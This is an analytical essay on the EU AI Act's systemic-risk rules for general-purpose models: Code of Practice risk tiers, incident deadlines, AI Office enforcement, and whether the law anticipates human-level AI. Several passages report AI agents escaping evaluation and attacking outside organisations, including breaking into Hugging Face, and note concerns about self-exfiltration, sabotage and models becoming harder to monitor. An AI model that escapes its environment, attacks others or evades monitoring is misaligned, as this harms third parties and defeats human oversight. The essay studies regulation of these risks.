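To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider first sets measurable "tiers" for it, based mainly on capabilities. For biological weapons, it might put a model that repeats what is in textbooks in the lowest tier, one that gives real help to a biology student in the next, and one that helps an expert make something new in the highest. At least one tier must be beyond any the model has reached. The provider then tests the model, adds a safety margin for errors and for safeguards that fail, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict,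 delay or withdraw it.

This procedure is stricter than anything in Article 55, but each provider sets the boundaries between tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, so two providers could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office receives their safety frameworks and a report on each model. It can disagree, but only if it understands the tests well enough.

Before a release, the provider must normally also let independent external evaluators assess the model. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act itself obliges companies to use external experts for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires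 evaluation but doesn't specify who must do it, and a recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", so the firm requirement to use external evaluators comes from the Code.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within 10 days and other serious harm within 15 days. The Code's security rules treat models as possible insider threats that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

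OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties. According to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, until a European standard exists, such a company must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

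### Where critics say the Code departs from the Act

In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), written in March while the Code was still a draft, some of the Act's negotiators objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

Article 3 of the AI Act mentions fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, but the final Code does not include them among the four risks that every signatory must assess. It requires providers to consider rights when they look for further systemic risks, but a provider can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to rights and do no further assessment of them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), however, lists threats to fundamental rights alongside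 those four risks.

The European Ombudsman is looking at a narrower gap, which concerns energy reporting. In October 2025 the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained that the Code excuses providers from reporting some energy data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only judge the Code as a whole and could not amend parts of it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). He also wanted the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity across the EU.

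Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked for a meeting with the Commission by 20 March. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later listed it as ongoing. The inquiry is separate from the ICCL's complaint about the ChatGPT link.

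The Commission's answer to Lagodinsky matters for the safety chapter too, although energy reporting has little to do with hacking or loss of control. If the Commission can only accept or reject the whole Code, its only good way to fix a single weak rule is to get the signatories to agree to a new version.

### The first requests for information

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models on the market before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The delays in the Digital Omnibus don't affect those powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the Omnibus was still under negotiation.

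According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it taken off the market. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks the orders could hurt companies more.

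Members of the public can't use the AI Office's new complaint tool to report breaches of the duties for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can report them through a separate channel. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, which may be the most useful of the three because few outsiders can see whether a company has tested a model properly.

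The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Companies with models in the systemic-risk category got additional questions about Article 55. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

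Not all of those companies necessarily make models with systemic risk, so their number is a poor estimate of how many providers are in the upper tier. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One, about safety and security, went to developers that the Commission has not named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

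Virkkunen gave more detail about the safety questions when she addressed the scientific panel on 9 October. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the questions cover security, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of, as well as external evaluation and monitoring after release.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations that year. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

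Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, a reporting duty won't reveal every incident, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

Several news outlets have called this an investigation, but Virkkunen said on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

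### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models reached three outside organisations in the same way. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and some lawyers say it doesn't. Besides the exception in the definition of a general-purpose model, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

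A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The official's position makes practical sense, but the text only partly supports it. Article 2 has no provision that ends the exclusion when a test goes wrong. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase was written for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI wasn't planning to test its agents on Hugging Face.

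The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before training is complete. Those provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. The exclusion also does not apply if the escaped model was already on sale when the test took place. The lawyers have a serious case if nobody outside the company had ever used the model, and a court may have to decide.

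Both companies' incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The duties were already in force, but a company facing a fine would probably argue that the Commission can't punish it for incidents that happened before then.

### Calls for full enforcement

CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes an open letter in which researchers and politicians urge von der Leyen and Virkkunen to make full use of their powers over models with systemic risk. Bengio signed it, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament. Bengio also sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

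The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, later wrote a more specific letter to the European Council with two MEPs and researchers including Russell. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check what companies declare about their computation and test results.

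That request addresses a real weakness, because the provider itself calculates whether its model is above the threshold, sets its own risk tiers and reports its own incidents. The Commission can demand the evidence for any of this, but somebody has to read it and repeat the tests if it looks wrong.

The AI Office has few people for such work. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU introduced a new enforcement team of 38 on 31 July. Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can draw on the scientific panel's 60 experts and hire outside evaluators, but the new team has about one person for each of the more than 30 companies it has to deal with.

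## Does the category assume that human-level AI is coming?

The systemic-risk category probably does not assume that human-level AI is coming. It rests on the idea that the most capable models are the most dangerous, and its drafters clearly expected those models to change. But they could have written much the same rules if they had thought human-level AI was merely possible. There is still some support for the opposite view, because several parts of the category make more sense for models much more capable than those of 2023.

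### The case for yes

The category's standard for capability rises as the most advanced models improve. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. Legislators who expected AI to stay roughly as it was in 2023 could instead have used a fixed list of GPT-4's worrying abilities.

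The legislators also made the rules easy to revise. In Recital 111 (Council of the EU, 2024), they wrote that benchmarks should supplement the adjustable computation threshold. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII, and the AI Office is responsible for encouraging revisions of the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a reply to an advisory committee that had remarked on the rapid pace of AI, justifies such powers on the grounds that rules for a new technology have to be "flexible and future-proof".

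Annex XIII comes closer to describing AGI than any other part of the systemic-risk category. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must look at how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones and how autonomous it is. A model that rated very highly on all three could do most jobs, learn the rest and work without supervision, which is roughly what people mean by AGI.

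The category also requires a model to be general-purpose, which would be odd if the legislators cared only about danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, meets many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk but could fall outside the category because the Act leaves "generality" unclear. The paper suggests that ESM3 may still qualify under Recital 98, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data in a certain way. If that argument fails, the strictest rules could miss a specialised model that helps someone make a toxin, while still applying to a general-purpose chatbot whose training took enough computation.

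The legislators also chose to mention dangers that were not pressing concerns with the GPT-4 of 2023, which mostly answered questions and kept no memory between conversations. Recital 110 includes problems of control, models that copy themselves and models that train other models. It also states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. In August 2026, Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that humans losing control of AI was among the most serious security risks, and that "of course it is a risk that has been taken into account" (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

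### The case for no

Neither "AGI", "human-level AI" nor any other obvious equivalent appears in the recitals that explain the category, in Articles 51 to 55, which create it and set out the duties, or in Annex XIII.

None of the triggers refers to human performance either. They depend on how a model compares with other models, or on a count, such as the number of floating-point operations or registered business users. Even the Annex XIII items on autonomy and learning do not use human ability as a benchmark.

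This has two consequences that would be strange in a law about human-level AI. First, the category would have members even if all models were weak. If progress had stopped with GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-3 would still be among the most advanced models, so on a literal reading it would have high-impact capabilities. Second, a human-level model could eventually drop out of the category. If one appeared in 2027 and far better models had overtaken it by 2032, it would no longer match the most advanced models, and its provider could argue that it no longer belonged in the category. Yet it would be as able to do people's jobs, or to help a terrorist, as it was in 2027. A legislator who thought AI became dangerous at human level would not have excluded such a model merely because others were more advanced.

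The moving test also doesn't by itself show that the category assumes human-level AI is coming. A city could require extra fire inspections for its ten tallest buildings without expecting anyone to build a taller one. The rule would cover new skyscrapers, but it would work just as well if construction stopped. Powers of revision are common too. EU legislators let the Commission update technical details in laws on many subjects, including cosmetics and car emissions, and people don't take this as a sign that legislators expected radical change in those fields.

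The negotiators lowered the computation threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in the last days of the talks. This moved it away from future models and towards GPT-4, which already existed.

A model's reach can also place it in the category. Under Recital 111, a model should qualify if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Article 51 similarly lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models. On this reading, a mediocre chatbot could enter the category because half the companies in Europe had built products on it, a reason unrelated to human-level AI.

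Reach alone might not be enough, though. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) starts its survey of the field from that definition. The chatbot's provider would point to the definition, and a court would give it more weight than a recital. The argument from reach is weaker than the arguments from the triggers, but it still shows that the legislators were thinking partly about how widely a fault could spread.

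The dangers listed in Recital 110 don't require human-level AI. Computer worms were already copying themselves in the 1980s. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their developers' control at a time when AI still couldn't do most professional work reliably. The legislators couldn't have known about that attack in 2023, so it is fair to say they were looking ahead when they put loss of control in the Act. But GPT-4 was much closer to software that can escape its programmers' control than to software that can replace them.

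The provider of a model that reached human level would owe the same four duties as the provider of a model that had only just crossed the threshold. The Act sets no licence requirement, additional tier or emergency procedure for human-level models.

### If progress stalls

A more modest view, between these, is that the category is a precaution that works whatever the pace of progress. One way to test this is to check how the rules would work in different futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, does something similar for policy in general. Its *AI preparedness* identifies twenty measures that perform well in all five of its AI scenarios, and warns that betting heavily on one outcome leaves a government unprepared for the others.

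If the best models at the end of 2028 were no better than those of late 2026, the leading models would stay in the category and others would join them, since a model only has to match the best. Cheaper computation would bring in still more. If training a model at the threshold costs €40 million now and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same training run would cost €10 million in five years, which a mid-sized company might well be able to afford.

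All these companies would have to meet the full set of duties. The work would get easier, because they would all be testing for familiar dangers, and the Code would excuse many of the companies from external evaluation.

The Commission would have time to learn how to supervise these models. The category might become too broad, but the Commission could raise the threshold, or accept more arguments that a particular model is an exception, to avoid supervising dozens of companies whose models pose little danger. The category would still have a purpose, because the models of 2026 can already carry out cyberattacks.

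### If progress continues steadily

If the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts kept doubling every seven months, the older and slower of the trends that METR's measurements suggest, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 420 hours, or two and a half working months, by the end of 2028. Models would then be much more useful than today's but would still fail too often to replace most professionals.

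Each new leading model would enter the category, normally because of the amount of computation used to train it. Older models above the threshold would stay in the category until the Commission raised the threshold or their providers persuaded it to remove them. The Commission could also designate an efficient model that fell below the threshold.

The duties would become harder to meet even if no one amended them. Article 55 requires evaluation with methods that reflect the state of the art, so a provider couldn't keep using tests from 2025. Each time a model reached the highest risk tier its provider had defined under the Code, the provider would have to define a higher one.

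Changing the threshold is slower, because the Commission's amendment takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. At this pace, task length would grow by about 80% in six months, which is awkward but manageable.

Staffing looks like the bigger problem. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says the small unit supervising the most advanced models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its present head, Matthieu Delescluse, has said the Commission has ways of making companies use the latest evaluation methods. His staff would need to understand those methods about as well as the companies do, and keep up as the methods changed.

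### If human-level AI arrives in 2027

In the third future, a company releases a model in autumn 2027 that matches people across most cognitive tasks. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must notify the Commission and take on the usual four duties. If the company has signed the Code, it must also judge that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable before releasing it.

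It might also come under another part of the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes draft Commission guidelines on "high-risk" AI systems, the category for uses such as sorting job applications. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider limited its purpose and excluded the high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. An AI worker advertised as able to do any job would therefore be high-risk once the rules for that category apply. But the Digital Omnibus has postponed those rules, and a provider could avoid them by excluding a few uses and selling the system for everything else.

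The Commission could use all its enforcement powers, up to a recall of the model. However, under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can ask the company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated grounds for concern, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. This is a sensible way to deal with a faulty product, but it could be slow if the product were improving every month.

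The article doesn't mention stopping a training run. The Commission could argue that a pause is one way of reducing a risk, and the company would presumably disagree. A recall would do little about a model whose parameters were free to download, since people would already have copies. In Recital 112 the legislators conceded that enforcing the rules may be harder after an open-source release.

A human-level model trained below the threshold would also be in the category. If it had 60 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the usual formula would give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption wouldn't apply. But the presumption is only a shortcut for deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and this model would have them because it would be at least as good as the most advanced models. Its provider would owe the same four duties.

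The provider would also have to notify the Commission, because the duty in Article 52 covers any model with high-impact capabilities. A small company might think it had nothing to report, since the recital discusses notification mainly in connection with the threshold. If the company did not notify the Commission, the Commission could designate the model without first changing the threshold. Evidence would not be hard to find, because newspapers would report on a model that could do most office work.

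The case for applying the Act is much weaker if the company doesn't release the model at all. The company might instead use the model in its laboratory to design a successor, and claim that the Act's exception for research exempts it from any obligations, including notification. Recital 97 gives the Commission some support by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even when a company uses its own model only internally. But the same recital repeats the exception for research. Lawyers could dispute whether a company that uses a human-level model as its research department is still only doing research, and the dispute could last longer than the model needs to design its successor.

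In September 2026, von der Leyen warned about a similar situation, in which models help build more capable versions of themselves. The category works well for a human-level model that anyone can buy, even one trained cheaply, but poorly for one that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The four tests applied

The first section proposed four tests for an implicit assumption. The category fails the first because it doesn't name the arrival of human-level AI. The closest phrase, "alignment with human intent", is in a recital and applies to weak models as well as strong ones.

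It also fails the second, because no trigger depends on human-level AI. A human-level model would enter the category in 2027 because it was among the best available, as any other leading model would.

It is harder to say whether the rules would be different without the assumption. The fair comparison is with legislators who thought human-level AI was possible but didn't count on it, and they could have written every rule in the category. Some of the real legislators' choices would be hard to explain if they had been counting on it for the late 2020s. They gave the Commission no enforcement powers over these models until two years after the Act entered into force. They gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. They also left it unclear how the Act treats a model that stays in the laboratory, where a human-level model would first exist.

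There is some evidence that the category does assume human-level AI is coming. Kutterer thinks the 2023 debate about existential risk helped shape the upper tier, and quite possibly the tier would not exist without such worries. But this doesn't show that the negotiators expected extreme danger, since people also prepare for dangers they only consider possible.

This test is demanding, and perhaps hardly any law would pass it, but a law could. For example, if a law began paying every adult a basic income in 2030 on the grounds that machines would have taken most jobs by then, its assumption would be obvious.

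That law would also have no purpose if the machines were never built, which is the subject of the fourth test. The systemic-risk category would still have one, because testing models for help with biological weapons and protecting them from theft would be useful even if AI never got any better than it is now.

So the category is a precaution, but it does rest on some assumptions, including that more capable models are more dangerous, that computation is a fair guide to capability, and that there will be time to react. Companies have days to report an incident and weeks to notify the Commission of a model, and the Commission needs months to amend a threshold. This timetable is reasonable if AI improves steadily, but it would be among the first things to fail if human-level AI arrived suddenly. The Act therefore fits a belief in gradual progress better than a belief that human-level AI is about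 to appear.

### A bill that names superintelligence

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a more explicit text, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025). It opens by stating that the United States needs a testing programme "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". The senators described this advance as already happening.

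The bill then defines "artificial superintelligence". An AI qualifies if it has three characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives;
- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks";
- it may be able to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

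This definition requires a system to match people, not surpass them, so the senators' "superintelligence" is closer to AGI plus some autonomy and a capacity for self-improvement.

Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run the testing programme, and developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part before releasing them. A developer that didn't would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control. They would also propose ways for the government to prevent or manage its development, including nationalisation, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise".

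The bill passes the first test easily, and with the proposals for nationalisation it arguably passes the second. But its main trigger, like the EU's, is a training-compute threshold. A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations, so a human-level model trained with less would not be covered. Officials could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The European Commission could designate such a model by itself, so the AI Act is better prepared for AGI on this point, even though only the bill mentions AGI.

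The bill is also mostly a precaution. The tests would cover weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI that deceives its operators, all of which matter even without superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If superintelligence never came, only the planning for it would have been unnecessary.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Its analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), calls the US Congress bill "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks and finds only a handful of small problems. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the bill as a proposal in February 2026.

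### Is the Act fit for AGI anyway?

Much of the writing on the AI Act and AGI is about whether the law is ready for AGI, which it could be even if its drafters didn't expect AGI. That question predates the systemic-risk category. *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a book chapter written while the EU was still making its AI policy, asks whether that policy was relevant to AGI at all and notes that nobody knew whether AGI was feasible.

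Some of the early criticism is out of date. Ide-Kostic (2023) argued in *From AI to AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)* that the EU would have to go beyond the AI Act, because the draft didn't deal with malicious use or with aligning AI with human values. The text of the final Act covers both. Recital 110 mentions them, and providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce such dangers. In June 2023, Ide-Kostic also made the strong claim that digital intelligence already surpassed human capabilities.

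The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task*, published in the month the Act entered into force, raises the concern that the Act "might not foresee" revolutionary changes such as AGI. It also notes that the Commission can update the Act and that the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough for many future kinds. These points largely answer the concern, because the Act can cover a model that legislators didn't foresee, provided that somebody puts it on the market.

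*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* argues that the Act moved the EU from reacting to AI towards governing it in advance, but leaves open whether the rules can be enforced and will stay suitable. The Act is largely a product-safety law with some protection of fundamental rights added. Product safety works best when a product doesn't change after testing, but an AI model can do more when somebody gives it new tools. The legislators saw part of this problem. They acknowledged in Recital 111 that a model's full capabilities may become clear only after people start using it, and they want providers to continue assessing risks after release.

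A further objection, made in Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, is that a law which treats systemic risk as a property of models will lead to technical compliance measures and neglect the institutions and social conditions that decide whether harm occurs. This is a little unfair, since a model's reach, its access to tools and the way its provider releases it also count under the Act. But it is a good objection for human-level AI. A laboratory test can show that a model is able to do an accountant's work, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, which depends on employers, unions and tax law.

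Policy institutes that take AGI seriously tend to want measures beyond the Act. CFG's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written with RAND Europe and several universities and research institutes, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. It concludes that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and recommends that the Commission President order an AGI Preparedness Report with the political weight of Mario Draghi's report on the European economy. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which no EU institution commissioned, independent experts try to plan for economic strength, protection from sudden shocks and robust public institutions. Both projects would still be useful if every provider fully obeyed the AI Act, because a government can't learn how to run an economy in which AI does most of the work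 by testing models for dangerous abilities.

The Commission's own advisers have also asked for more. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They want the EU to enforce the Act, avoid weakening it and keep the rules in step with the technology. They also want stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous uses of AI and for uses that would be hard to reverse. The statement's abstract does not mention AGI, and its advice would be sound whether or not AGI arrives.

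The AI Office does not seem to have said publicly whether the Act is ready for AGI. The closest statement is an answer about AI agents on its help site, where the European Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary" because agents are recent and changing fast. The Commission adds that the office is watching developments and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

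Virkkunen is more confident. Arab48 reports that in October 2026 she said the EU had sufficient tools against AI systems that get out of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she also praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI bots. Others are waiting to see the tools in use. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to enforce the Act firmly, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

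Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That would include a human-level model that only its developers knew about, unless the exception for research applies.
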